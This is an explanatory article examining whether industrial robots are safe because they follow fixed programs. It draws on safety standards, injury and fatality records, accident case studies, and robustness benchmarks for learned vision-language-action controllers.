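# Are today's robots safe because they follow fixed programs? How robots are tested for safety across scenarios

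## The claim, and the parts of a robot that bear on safety

An industrial robot is a powered, computer-controlled arm that moves along three or more axes and that users can reprogram for different jobs, such as welding, painting or packing. The first, the Unimate, stored its movements as step-by-step digital commands. Its makers showed it in Chicago in 1961, and General Motors put it to work in a die-casting factory, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an introduction to the current robot safety standard by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). By the end of 2018, workplaces worldwide had more than 2 million robots, according to an industry estimate in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter that OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, wrote for its inspectors.

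Before a robot goes into service, engineers list the ways it could hurt someone, add protections, and watch how it behaves in a range of described situations, called scenarios. Many people think today's robots do well in these tests because each one follows fixed rules for a single task and so can't do anything surprising. It matters whether they are right, because manufacturers have begun to replace hand-written rules with software trained on data. That change would remove the protection if it comes from the rules, but would leave much of it in place if it comes from a fence.

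### An arm that packs boxes

A robot arm at the end of a warehouse conveyor might lift goods off the belt, swing round and set them down in an open carton. It has no fence around it, and staff walk past all day, some within its reach. A laser scanner measures how near they are. The arm slows down when someone enters an outer zone and stops when they enter an inner one.

In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a two-armed robot without a fence on a working electric-motor production line in Korea for 5 hours and 10 minutes. The robot slowed or paused when workers approached to load parts, then resumed by itself.

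If the packing arm is fenced, the fence keeps people out of reach while the arm runs by itself, and opening the gate stops the arm. A technician who has to go inside while the power is on puts the arm in manual mode. It then moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the technician holds a switch in its middle position.

### The claim at its strongest

A programmed controller is software that turns sensor readings into motion using rules that people wrote. On the packing arm, one rule might be that when an item breaks the light beam, the arm moves to the belt, closes the gripper, lifts, and moves to the carton. Factory engineers mostly write these rules by "teaching" the arm a fixed list of positions and actions, which it then largely replays, as Kim and colleagues describe.

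Because a fixed program specifies the arm's positions, an engineer can trace the whole volume of space that the arm sweeps through. The speeds and loads are known too, so the engineer can work out how hard the arm could hit a person and how far away a guard or scanner zone has to begin. Tests are repeatable because the same program in the same conditions produces nearly the same motion. The robot also stays the same between passing the test and going into service. Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1 safety* notes that current methods of proving a system safe assume that it will never change, whereas a system that learns does change.

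Researchers who want stronger protections for newer robots agree with much of this. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), Alexander Robey, first author of a paper on AI-controlled robots, says that shutting a robot down at predefined limits was often enough "because most risks could be anticipated in advance".

The argument also has an exact form. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, define physical safety as the avoidance of an unsafe subset of the physical states of the robot and its environment. Write $U$ for those unsafe states, for example "the arm is moving fast and a head is in its path". Write $R$ for every state that can come about while the program runs. The robot is safe if the two sets have no member in common:

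$$R \cap U = \varnothing$$

A fixed program is supposed to make $R$ small and known in advance, so that engineers can check it against $U$.

The difficulty is that $R$ includes states of the surroundings as well as of the robot. The program determines where the arm goes but doesn't control where people walk. OSHA describes a robot's pattern of movement as predictable if the workpiece and the environment stay constant. Even then, the manual warns, programs are typically complex, some movements happen so rarely that workers don't expect them, and one program can call another that runs at a different speed. On the packing arm, a routine for clearing a jammed carton might run once a month, along a path that nobody who walks by has ever seen the arm take. A person in the aisle could not foresee that movement, even though an engineer with access to the program could.

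### Three claims in one sentence

"Robots are safe because they follow fixed programs" makes three claims: that current robots are safe, that they follow programs written for one task, and that these programs make them safe. Each claim needs different evidence.

Injury rates among people exposed to robots are the main evidence on whether current robots are safe. The answer also depends on what counts as harm. Roboticists have traditionally counted collisions, falls, dropped objects and excessive force. Sinha and colleagues add harms that can't be detected by measuring position or force, such as a household robot serving peanuts to someone with an allergy.

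Factory arms still mostly follow task-specific programs, Kim and colleagues report, but their own motor line combined programmed and learned control. A hand-written scheduler ran the sequence of steps and replayed pre-taught motions for the regular parts of the job. The fiddly parts were left to learned controllers, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. The one that pushed cables into holes, with a clearance of 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres, was trained on 185 recorded episodes, less than 20 minutes of data. On the packing arm, a learned controller might choose where to grip a crumpled bag after training on thousands of recorded grasps, without anyone having written a rule about bags.

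Even a fixed program can be replaced, because an industrial robot is reprogrammable by definition and the user may write or change the program, according to OSHA's glossary. An arm that packs boxes this month may load a press next month, at different speeds and along different paths, and its owner could learn little about the new job from the old tests. A learned controller can also be as fixed as a program. Robohub's objection applies to systems that keep learning in use. If the developers freeze the software after training, it stays the same from one day to the next, but they have no readable set of rules from which to work out $R$.

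Even if robots are safe and do follow fixed programs, the programs may not be the reason they are safe. If the warehouse removes the fence around the packing arm and leaves the program alone, the danger to passers-by goes up, although no rule has changed. If it keeps the fence but replaces the program with a learned controller, people outside are about as safe as before, so long as the fence holds and the arm throws nothing over it. OSHA also describes an accident in which, as far as the account goes, the program ran as written. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent the signal to resume, and the robot continued along its programmed path and struck the worker.

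The fixed program still matters. Robey's remark suggests a fairer version of the explanation, in which the shutdown protects people and the program's predictability helps engineers decide where to set the limit that triggers the shutdown.

### From a command to a motion

The division of labour is easier to see by following one command, "put this item in the carton", through the packing arm.

Encoders in the packing arm's joints measure the angle of each one, which together give the arm's posture, and a light beam or camera detects the item on the belt. These sensor readings go to the task software, which selects the next action. This software is the part that may be either programmed or learned. The packing arm's software has to do little more than pick up an item, carry it and place it, but in more versatile robots the task software has several layers. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur,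 Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant robot. Its top layer breaks an order for a table into smaller tasks, the middle layer replans when something blocks the way, and the bottom layer handles perception, navigation and movement.

Motion control turns the chosen action into movement. The main controller plans a path for the arm and uses a kinematic model to work out how each joint should move over time. This model describes the arm's geometry and relates joint angles to the position of the hand. The controller then sends target values to the drives and checks that the robot moves correctly, as Frigeni explains in *Main Controller* (2023). The drives feed current to the motors, which turn the joints.

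A robot's safety function runs separately from its task software, detecting dangerous conditions and limiting or stopping motion. Traditional designs put the two on different chips. Texas Instruments' *Dual external safety controllers* (2022) shows two safety devices, each with its own data, clock and power paths, next to the processor that runs the application. Chip makers are now combining these parts.

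On a real arm the split is quite fine-grained. The *Safety Functions Table* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of arms for shared workspaces, lists limits on joint position, speed, force and momentum, among others. If the arm exceeds a limit, or the safety system has a fault, the robot stops and the motors lose power. If an outside device such as the packing arm's scanner signals a stop, the arm halts but the motors keep their power, so work can resume quickly. After a stop for excessive force, the arm also backs off a little. The table assigns the stop to the safety function and the backing-off to the standard controller, so only the stop has a safety rating, a measure of how reliably it works.

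This second path works the same way however the task software was made. A person in the inner zone triggers the same stop whether an engineer wrote the packing rules or training produced them. That is why *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) says that vision-language-action models, large learned controllers that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, must work with certified safety mechanisms and emergency stops in factories.

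The safety function also has gaps, because it responds only to what it measures. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that the built-in system does not monitor the gripper or its cable. If the packing arm's gripper lets go in mid-swing, a heavy item can fly into the aisle while every joint stays within its limits. These arms can also take up to 500 milliseconds to bring the reduced limits into force after an outside signal, and someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres in that time. Whoever draws the scanner's outer zone has to allow for that distance, so they need to know how fast people move through that aisle.

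### Hazard, risk, operating domain and scenario

The European Union's machinery regulation defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health", so the packing arm's swing is a hazard even at night, when the aisle is empty.

Risk combines how likely an injury is with how bad it would be. In OSHA's method, assessors estimate how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and how well they could avoid it. Suppose people pass the open arm 300 times a day, seven days a week, while a technician enters the fenced version once a week. A blow would be equally severe in both cases, but people are exposed to the open arm 2,100 times as often. The technician stands closer and stays longer, though, so the fence reduces the risk by less than a factor of 2,100.

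A robot's operating domain is the set of places, people, objects and conditions it is meant to be used in. For the packing arm, that might be a dry indoor aisle, adult staff on foot, and goods of up to 5 kilograms. The idea is best known from self-driving cars, where engineers call it the operational design domain, and Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* extends it to rail, logistics and mobile robots. People will stray outside any operating domain, and EU law requires manufacturers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which here would include staff cutting through the inner zone. The domain also determines which rules apply. The current standard for industrial robot installations, from the international standards body ISO (2025), excludes places open to the public, so it would not cover the same arm in a shop.

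A scenario describes a situation in which testers observe the robot's behaviour, including the surroundings, people, objects and events. *RoboVAST* (Pasch, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. "A person crosses the aisle while the arm carries a load" is an abstract scenario. Adding ranges, such as a walking speed of 0.5 to 2 metres per second and a load of up to 5 kilograms, makes it a logical scenario. A concrete scenario, which a tester can run, fixes every value. For example, the person comes from the left at 1.4 metres per second while the arm carries 3 kilograms at full speed. The tester also needs a pass/fail rule, which software testers call an oracle. For the packing arm, the rule could be that the arm must have stopped before the person comes within its reach.

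## Check the injury record of programmed robots

For decades US injury statistics had no separate code for robots, so researchers who wanted to count the people robots had killed at work had to search written accident descriptions for likely words and read the matches. Layne (2023) did this in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, a study at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research body for workplace safety. Most of the deaths he found appear to involve traditional industrial robots, so his study is a reasonable source on the safety record of programmed machines.

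### Forty-one deaths in 26 years

Layne used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics documents each work death using death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. He searched the descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless", "laser guided" and "exoskeleton", then read the matches to check that a robot had contributed to the death. He counted a death if a robot arm knocked someone into a second machine that killed them, but not if the description mentioned robots only because the worker normally operated one.

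That left 41 deaths, of which 34 involved stationary robots. In 32, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. In 24, someone was doing maintenance on the robot. Seventeen of the maintenance descriptions specified the type of work, and 12 of those involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne treats the maintenance figure as a minimum because many descriptions lacked detail. Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that, but the rise may only mean that officials had begun to write fuller accounts.

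A robot that moves under its own power may be following its program or malfunctioning. Layne's categories don't distinguish between the two, so we can't tell from his totals whether programs fail. The totals do show that most of the people who died were near the robot for a reason unrelated to its production program.

An earlier official figure was higher, although it covered a shorter period. When NIOSH opened its robotics research centre in 2017, it announced 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. That number also came from keyword searches of the census, according to ISHN's *OSHA in the age of robotics*. The most likely reason for the drop to 41 is that Layne read the search results and removed the false matches.

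Keyword searches can return false hits. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" lists 20 accidents from January 2019 to February 2024, nine of them fatal, and one of the fatal ones is titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes". NIOSH has since adopted the lower count of 41 in *Robotics in the Workplace*. Layne thinks even 41 is too low, because he did not search for words such as "manipulator" and because some descriptions had too little detail to confirm that the machine was a robot.

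### Injuries that people survived

Deaths are a small part of the harm. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which resulted in 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. They conclude that robots need guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet. A scanner that reliably detects a person walking down an aisle may miss a hand that reaches in beside the gripper.

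The largest set of injuries comes from Ohio's state insurance system for injured workers. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) began with 2,399 claims that matched their keywords. Three reviewers read each claim and found that 1,076 involved robots. In 85% of these, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days of work. Six claims for permanent total disability accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

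Many of these 1,076 injuries had nothing to do with a robot's program, so the total overstates how often robot behaviour hurt people. About a fifth of the claims (222) were for overexertion, such as a back strain from lifting robot parts or loading a machine. In 202 claims, the robot had no power when the injury happened.

Suresh and colleagues report that 75.7% of the Ohio claims involved "robotic arms for collaborative applications". The reviewers counted a claim as collaborative if it involved an application such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection or welding, a definition that the study attributes to the ISO 10218 robot standard. Ordinary industrial arms also do all of these jobs, often behind a fence, so the figure doesn't show what share of the injuries came from cobots, the arms that manufacturers sell for work alongside people. The claims also begin in 2001, while the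 standards for collaborative arms that the study mentions date from 2012 and 2016.

The study's data on cages give another reason to treat the 75.7% figure with caution. The descriptions showed an uncaged robot in 336 claims and a caged one in 150, and were unclear in the other 590. Since 815 claims were labeled collaborative, at least 479 of those had no record of an uncaged robot. The 75.7% describes the kind of work people were doing and doesn't measure how often arms built for shared workspaces hurt anyone.

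South Korean records give more detail about what the robot was doing. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, examined 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance, 11% during installation or preparation, and 46% while the robot was in operation. Lee and colleagues attribute the accidents during operation to irregular jobs rather than normal running, such as pulling out a foreign object without stopping the robot properly, or leaning in to check a product. In 12 of the 369 cases, a flying object hit someone after a part or tool came off the robot, a failure that a correct program does not prevent.

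### Three deaths, step by step

Totals like these say little about whether the software did what its programmers intended. For that one has to go through single accidents.

Robert Williams worked at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, where robotic transfer vehicles fetched parts from tall storage racks. He died on 25 or 26 January 1979 (accounts differ). According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, he went into the third level of the racks to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* instead says that the robot was working too slowly and Williams was fetching a part himself. His family argued that the machine had no safety mechanisms and did not sound a warning. A jury awarded them $10 million (The Michigan Daily, 1983).

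Williams climbed into the storage system that day because something in it had evidently gone wrong. But these accounts don't describe the vehicle leaving its route or making a movement that its program did not call for. Layne adds that the robot kept working and that nobody found Williams for another 30 minutes. On this evidence, Williams went in because of a fault in the storage system, and the vehicle killed him while operating normally. A court's summary can't replace an engineering investigation, though, so a fault in the vehicle remains possible.

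The 1984 death is much better documented, because NIOSH sent a team to the plant. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), from the US public-health agency CDC, describes a die-casting robot in Michigan that ran a 27-step program in about a minute. The robot pulled a casting from the machine, dipped it in a cooling tank and put it into a press that trimmed the edges. A safety rail with an electrically interlocked gate ran along two sides of the robot's working space.

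At about 1 p.m. on 21 July, the 34-year-old operator got inside the rail, probably by going over, under or around it. At about 1.15 p.m. someone found him pinned between the back of the robot and a steel pole. The robot had stalled and was still pressing on his chest. He died five days later. Nobody knows why he went in, but an air gun lay beside him, so he may have been blowing scrap metal off the floor. Another employee usually did that job while the robot was on hold.

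The man had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had finished a one-week robot course about a month earlier. Colleagues had seen him inside before while the robot was running, and had warned him. Neither he nor they seem to have realised that the pole was dangerous. The company had installed it as a safety measure to restrict unwanted movement of the arm, but a person could be crushed between it and the back of the robot. CDC reports no fault in the program. The robot appears to have followed its programmed cycle in a space where the programmers expected nobody to be. Afterwards the company replaced the rail with a chain-link fence. CDC called this the first documented robot death in the United States, evidently unaware of Williams.

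The third death happened on 7 November 2023 at a plant in Goseong, South Korea, where a robot lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets. The victim, a man in his 40s who worked for a robotics company, was inspecting the robot's sensor. The robot gripped him and pressed him against the conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest. According to early reports, which spread worldwide, the robot had malfunctioned and identified the man as a box (The Korea Times, 2023, citing Yonhap).

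Police soon gave a different account. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), an unnamed police official said that the robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes, and that security footage showed the man moving near it with a box in his hands, which probably triggered it. "It's clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box," the official said, because the machine was not sophisticated enough. If that is right, the robot detected a real box and responded as it would to any other. Nothing in the police account suggests that it could tell a person from a box. Police were still checking for technical defects when they made these statements, so a fault remains possible here too.

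Other deaths have happened in the same way. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Worker fatally injured by a robot palletiser* (2013) describes an operator at a fertiliser factory who entered the robot's fenced area with the power still on. He accidentally set off a light sensor, and the arm moved and trapped him against steel rollers. The fence had a gap wide enough to squeeze through without triggering any safety device.

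Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe a 2015 accident at an American water-bottling company in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*. A worker heard the alarm on a driverless forklift that had stopped for an obstruction. Investigators believe he pulled a piece of plastic off the forks without pressing the emergency stop. With the obstruction gone, the forklift resumed as designed, and its raised forks came down on him. He was probably crouching outside the area its sensor covered.

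There is good evidence that the machines ran as designed in the 1984 and 2015 cases, and weaker evidence that they did in the 1979 and 2023 cases. As far as the accounts show, the programs had no information about whether a person was there. Investigators write up some accidents far more fully than others, so nobody can work out from a handful of cases what share of Layne's 41 deaths came from software faults. But the Michigan robot was, as far as anyone could find, following its program when it killed its operator, and one well-documented death is enough to refute the strong form of the claim, that a robot is safe because it follows its program.

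### Do few deaths mean safe robots?

*Robotics research in other industries* (Carr, 2023) presents the same numbers favorably. Its slide headed "Traditional robots have a good safety record" lists the 41 deaths Layne reported.

This argument has some merit. Forty-one deaths in 26 years is about 1.6 a year for the whole United States. Even if Layne missed half of the deaths, the true figure would be only about three a year. The yearly count also changed little as robots became more common. Layne found seven deaths in the six years from 1992 to 1997, then nine, nine, seven and nine in the next four five-year periods. Over roughly the same time, companies worldwide went from installing about 50,000 industrial robots a year to about 400,000.

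To judge safety from this, we need a rate, meaning deaths divided by some measure of how much danger people were exposed to. Layne doesn't give one, and neither do Suresh and colleagues, who say they couldn't calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for all employers. Carr's slide doesn't give the number of robots or hours either.

The choice of measure matters a great deal. Let $D$ be deaths per year, $N$ the number of robots in use, $h$ the hours per year that people spend within reach of an average robot, and $r$ the deaths per hour of that exposure. Then

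$$D = r \times N \times h$$

Suppose $N$ grows eightfold while $D$ stays level. Deaths per robot, $D/N$, then fall to an eighth, and so does $r \times h$. Robots may have become eight times safer to stand beside, which would lower $r$. Or better factory fences may have cut the time people spent beside each robot to an eighth, which would lower $h$ and leave the robots as dangerous as before. The death count is consistent with either explanation, or a mixture of the two. The eightfold growth is only an illustration, since Layne's installation figures are worldwide and per year, while $N$ would have to be the number of robots at work in the United States.

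If a fence keeps everyone out of reach, a low death count is evidence that the fence works, but it reveals very little about whether the program is safe, because almost nobody was close enough for the robot to hit. Layne also emphasizes safeguards outside the program. To prevent deaths around traditional robots, he advises people to respect the guarded area, and to cut all power and lock it off before unusual jobs, so that nobody can restart the machine while a colleague is inside.

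The missing rate also limits what critics of robots can infer. At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance, but that does not prove that an hour of maintenance is more dangerous than an hour of other work equally close to a running robot. Maintenance staff may account for most of the hours people spend inside the fence.

Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Lee and colleagues report that Korea had more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries. But Korea also had one industrial robot for every ten employees in 2021, the highest ratio of any country and more than three times China's, according to the Associated Press story *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* in the Daily Herald. Korea's accident rate per robot might therefore look ordinary, or even low.

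Differences in what gets reported also distort the injury record. The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reports that Korean statistics for 2011 to 2020 list 355 people hurt or killed by industrial robots, of whom 29 (about 8%) died. In Ohio, one claim in 1,076 was for a death. The Ohio system probably recorded many cuts and bruises of a kind that seldom reached the Korean statistics, which is a more likely explanation for the gap than Korean robots being 80 times as lethal.

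Ohio's figures are also incomplete. The state system does not cover the self-employed or most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and some workers never file a claim because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system. These missing cases weaken any argument based on low injury counts, but they don't affect the finding that robots have killed people while running as programmed, which rests on known cases.

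Robot claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, and those in manufacturing fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may partly explain the decline. But claims would also fall if factories employed fewer people or if more firms left the state scheme to insure themselves. The 2020 figure may be unusually low because the pandemic shut many American factories for part of the year.

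### After a workplace adopts robots

A better test would compare injury rates in the same workplaces or industries before and after robots arrive. The number of workers or the hours they worked would supply the denominator. Suresh and colleagues summarise two results of this sort. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) found that exposure to robots in Germany was associated with a 4% fall in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5% fall in disability. Research in developing countries, including a study by Yang and colleagues (2022), found that injury rates rose in the first years after industries brought in robots and fell later, as safety rules took hold.

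The pattern in developing countries doesn't fit well with the idea that fixed programs make robots safe. Programmed robots were in use both in the years with more injuries and in the years with fewer. If programs alone made robots safe, injuries should not have risen when the robots arrived. Training, guarding and regulation are more likely to have changed over those years than the robots' use of programs, although a change in the kind of robot could also have contributed.

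The German result is good news for workers, but it is not direct evidence of how safe it is to stand next to a robot. A robot that takes over heavy lifting can prevent hundreds of back injuries, so the workplace's overall record will improve even if the robot occasionally breaks somebody's arm. Robots can also increase injuries without touching anyone. In a warehouse where robots bring shelves to human pickers, for example, the pickers may strain their shoulders because they have to work faster. A study that reports only total injuries would mix these effects. To learn about the robot's own behaviour, researchers need to count injuries caused by contact with a moving robot separately and know how long people spent within its reach.

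An employer can collect that last figure with equipment it may already own. If 300 people walk past the unfenced packing arm each day and each spends four seconds in the scanner's outer zone, the arm's total exposure to people is 20 minutes a day, or about 122 hours a year. A year without an injury would then cover only 122 hours of exposure, though the owner could also truthfully advertise "8,760 hours of safe operation". If the scanner's log also records how often the arm had to stop for someone in the inner zone, the owner can begin to see how much of that clean record depended on the stop.

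## Establish whether the robot is programmed, learned or both

Most of the robots in these injury records appear to have run programs that people wrote, so the records are a weaker guide to robots whose movements come from training. A tester needs to know early which kind of robot they have, but can seldom tell from the outside because identical arms can run different software. One arm can also combine both kinds, as on the Korean motor line, where a hand-written scheduler used learned controllers for the cable work.

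### Trace each decision to its origin

A robot may have separate modules for perception, planning and motion, or leave most of this work to one vision-language-action model, as Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*. Either way, a tester can break the packing arm's job into decisions: which item to pick, where it lies, how to grip it, what path to take, how fast to move and when to stop. For each decision, the tester asks the developer for either the rule or the training data. The grip point, for example, is programmed if the developer can show the line of code that sets it, and learned if they can produce only a large file of numbers and some recorded grasps. The decision to stop for a person should belong to the safety function.

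Developers can be wrong about their own robot, especially if it contains software from other companies, so it helps to check by experiment, with everyone out of the arm's reach. The tester moves a bag 5 centimetres along the belt and logs the joint angles. If the arm goes to the bag's old position, it is replaying stored positions. If it follows the bag, some software is locating the bag, and the tester can cover the camera to find out whether that software depends on images. The arm would follow the bag whether the recognition software is learned or hand-written, so the tester still needs the developer's records to tell which it is.

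Part of the controller may be outside the robot. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* describes DeepFleet, a learned model that coordinates the company's warehouse robots. Someone who examined only the software on one of those robots could miss DeepFleet, even though it affects the robot's route.

A person may also be controlling the robot. Most current uses of humanoid robots are specialised and often need a human operator to steer the robot remotely, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). A remote-controlled demonstration provides very little evidence of how the robot would behave without an operator.

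### Four designs for the packing arm

Suppose the warehouse is choosing between four versions of the packing arm, with the same motors, gripper and scanner but different task software.

In a fixed motion sequence, an engineer has stored every position, speed and waiting condition. A tester can read these and calculate where the arm will be at each step. The code doesn't include the engineer's assumptions about the warehouse, such as that cartons always stand on the same mark. The tester has to check those on site and measure physical quantities such as how far the arm travels before it stops. After an update, comparing the old and new files shows every line that changed, though one changed line may affect several routines if they share a speed setting.

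A programmed planner with learned object recognition can handle bags that arrive at odd angles. Software trained on labeled photographs turns each image into something like "bag, 32 centimetres along the belt, 8 centimetres high", and the planner uses hand-written rules to calculate a path to that point. The tester can tell from the rules how the arm will respond to any result from the recognition software, but can't tell which result a scene will produce, so the tester measures how often the software misses an item, gets its position wrong or mislabels it. The most dangerous error would be to label a forearm in a grey sleeve as a grey bag. If the supplier retrains the recognition software, the arm may move differently even though no motion rule has changed.

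A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction such as "put the bag in the carton" and outputs the arm's movements. The code shows the model's inputs, the format of its commands and whether anything limits their size. It doesn't show which movement a given image will produce, because that depends on a vast set of numbers adjusted during training. Nearly everything about the motion therefore has to be measured. Further training can change the arm's behaviour in any situation, including ones that aren't in the new data. Rewording the instruction can also change the motion, without any software update.

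Such a model can go through several versions quickly. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) worked with π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the American company Physical Intelligence, at a Siemens factory in Germany. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on their own data) after each of three rounds of data collection. This produced three different controllers with the same name, so a test report has to identify the exact version as well as the model.

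When a robot has a learned controller inside programmed limits, the controller proposes movements, and hand-written software blocks or alters any that would exceed those limits. Testers can read the limits and work out, for example, the fastest the arm could be moving when it hits someone. They have to measure whether the software acts in time and on correct information, and what the arm does within the limits. Updating the learned controller doesn't change the limits, provided that the update can't overwrite them.

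Sometimes the limits themselves depend on learned software. Tsai and colleagues discuss CORE, a system that uses camera images to infer where a robot should not go and then keeps it out of those areas. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures occurred because the system misread the situation or put the boundary in the wrong place, not because it failed to enforce a correct boundary. Reading the enforcement rule would therefore not have told a tester where the boundary would be.

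### How many robots still follow task-specific rules

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, and the federation, an industry body, forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026. Its count does not separate programmed robots from learned ones, and its definition of an industrial robot would also cover an arm that runs a vision-language-action model.

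The robots' ages are a better clue. Installations rose 11% in 2025, so factories must have installed about 540,000 robots in 2024 and roughly 1.1 million over the two years. Almost 3.9 million others were already at work before 2024, when vision-language-action models were still mostly laboratory projects. Some owners may have changed the software since. But given these ages and Kim and colleagues' report that factory arms mostly replay taught positions, most industrial robots very likely still follow task-specific programs.

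Humanoid robots are a much smaller group, and estimates of its size vary widely. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives two estimates of worldwide shipments from market researchers, 19,100 and more than 22,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% on a year earlier, according to *IDC: AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (Gasgoo, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body said that China alone had shipped more than 40,000, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026). Differences in definition may explain part of the gap. The International Federation of Robotics put 2025 sales at about 7,000, but it counted only robots taller than 140 centimetres for commercial and professional work beyond research and entertainment.

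Even 40,000 humanoids would equal only 0.8% of the 5 million industrial robots, though they would equal about 12% of the number that factories are likely to install in half a year. Few humanoids do factory work. More than 60% went into entertainment, education, research and data collection, according to Yang's DoNews report (2026) on figures from Counterpoint Research. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, or about 4,000 of Counterpoint's 22,000 robots in total.

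These shipments are a poor measure of how common learned control is. A humanoid may replay a fixed dance or have a human operator, and robots that aren't humanoids can use learned control. Zhu and colleagues, for example, ran their learned controller on two ordinary arms from Universal Robots.

Named deployments give more direct evidence. Amazon reportedly runs a learned controller with 62 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on 500 robots, which would be one in 2,000 of the million robots it says it has deployed. Yang reports that the Chinese company Galbot is developing a vision-language-action model for industry and announced in March 2026 that its installation on a production line at the battery maker CATL had passed acceptance. According to a blog from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the robot company Telexistence already has vision-language-action models in production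 for retail tasks.

Announcements can go out of date quickly. In October 2025, Amazon presented Blue Jay, an AI-based system that coordinates several robot arms (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*). By late February 2026, Amazon had stopped using it in its operations.

In late 2026, it is reasonable to expect an ordinary factory arm to follow a task-specific program, but a tester still has to check. It is plainly false that robots in general follow such programs.

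### How success falls when the scene changes

Researchers often test vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that Liu and colleagues published in 2023. In one task, a robot arm has to pick up a black bowl next to a cookie box and put it on a plate. Good models now succeed in more than 95% of runs when the test scenes resemble those in the training data.

Fei and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed those scenes to measure how much of that success would remain. Their benchmark has 10,030 variants, each with one of seven types of change. *DIVA* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, lists 1,599 variants with a different camera view, 1,525 with extra or displaced objects, 1,142 with different lighting and 1,537 with a reworded instruction. The rest change the arm's starting position, the background or the noise in the image. The reworded instructions keep their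 original meaning, for instance by replacing "pick up" with "grasp" (*Libra-VLA*, 2026). Under the official rules, the model trains only on the standard scenes and attempts each variant once.

OpenVLA, an open-source model from 2024, succeeded in 15.6% of the variants. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version, averaged 69.6%. It succeeded in 93.3% of runs with a new background, but only 56.4% with a moved camera and 31.9% when the arm started from a different position. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that image noise lowered its score by 20.4 points, which suggests that it scored about 96% on the unchanged tasks.

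That paper also introduces a newer model, w²VLA. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for w²VLA, MCF-Proto from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), and the model in *ΔWAM* (2026). The ΔWAM model is a related kind of learned controller that uses predictions of how a scene will change.

| Model | Camera moved | Objects added or moved | Lighting changed | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
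| OpenVLA (2024) | 0.8 | 28.5 | 8.1 | 23.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 56.4 | 74.2 | 88.7 | 79.5 |
| MCF-Proto (May 2026) | 69.7 | 82.1 | 98.3 | 80.1 |
| w²VLA (June 2026) | 9.8 | 67.3 | 87.0 | 88.6 |
| ΔWAM (October 2026) | 60.9 | 58.4 | 86.8 | 91.2 |

The 2026 models do far better than OpenVLA, but each still fails often under some changes. w²VLA scored 88.6% on the unchanged tasks. Rewording the instructions did not lower its score, because one part of the model interprets the sentence and the part that produces the movement never receives the raw wording. Moving the camera lowered its score by 78.8 points. ΔWAM scored 98.2% on the unchanged tasks and 96.2% from new starting positions, compared with less than a third for OpenVLA-OFT from new starting positions. However, ΔWAM failed in about four runs out of ten when the camera or the objects moved. The best competitor in its comparison still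 failed in about a quarter of the runs with a moved camera.

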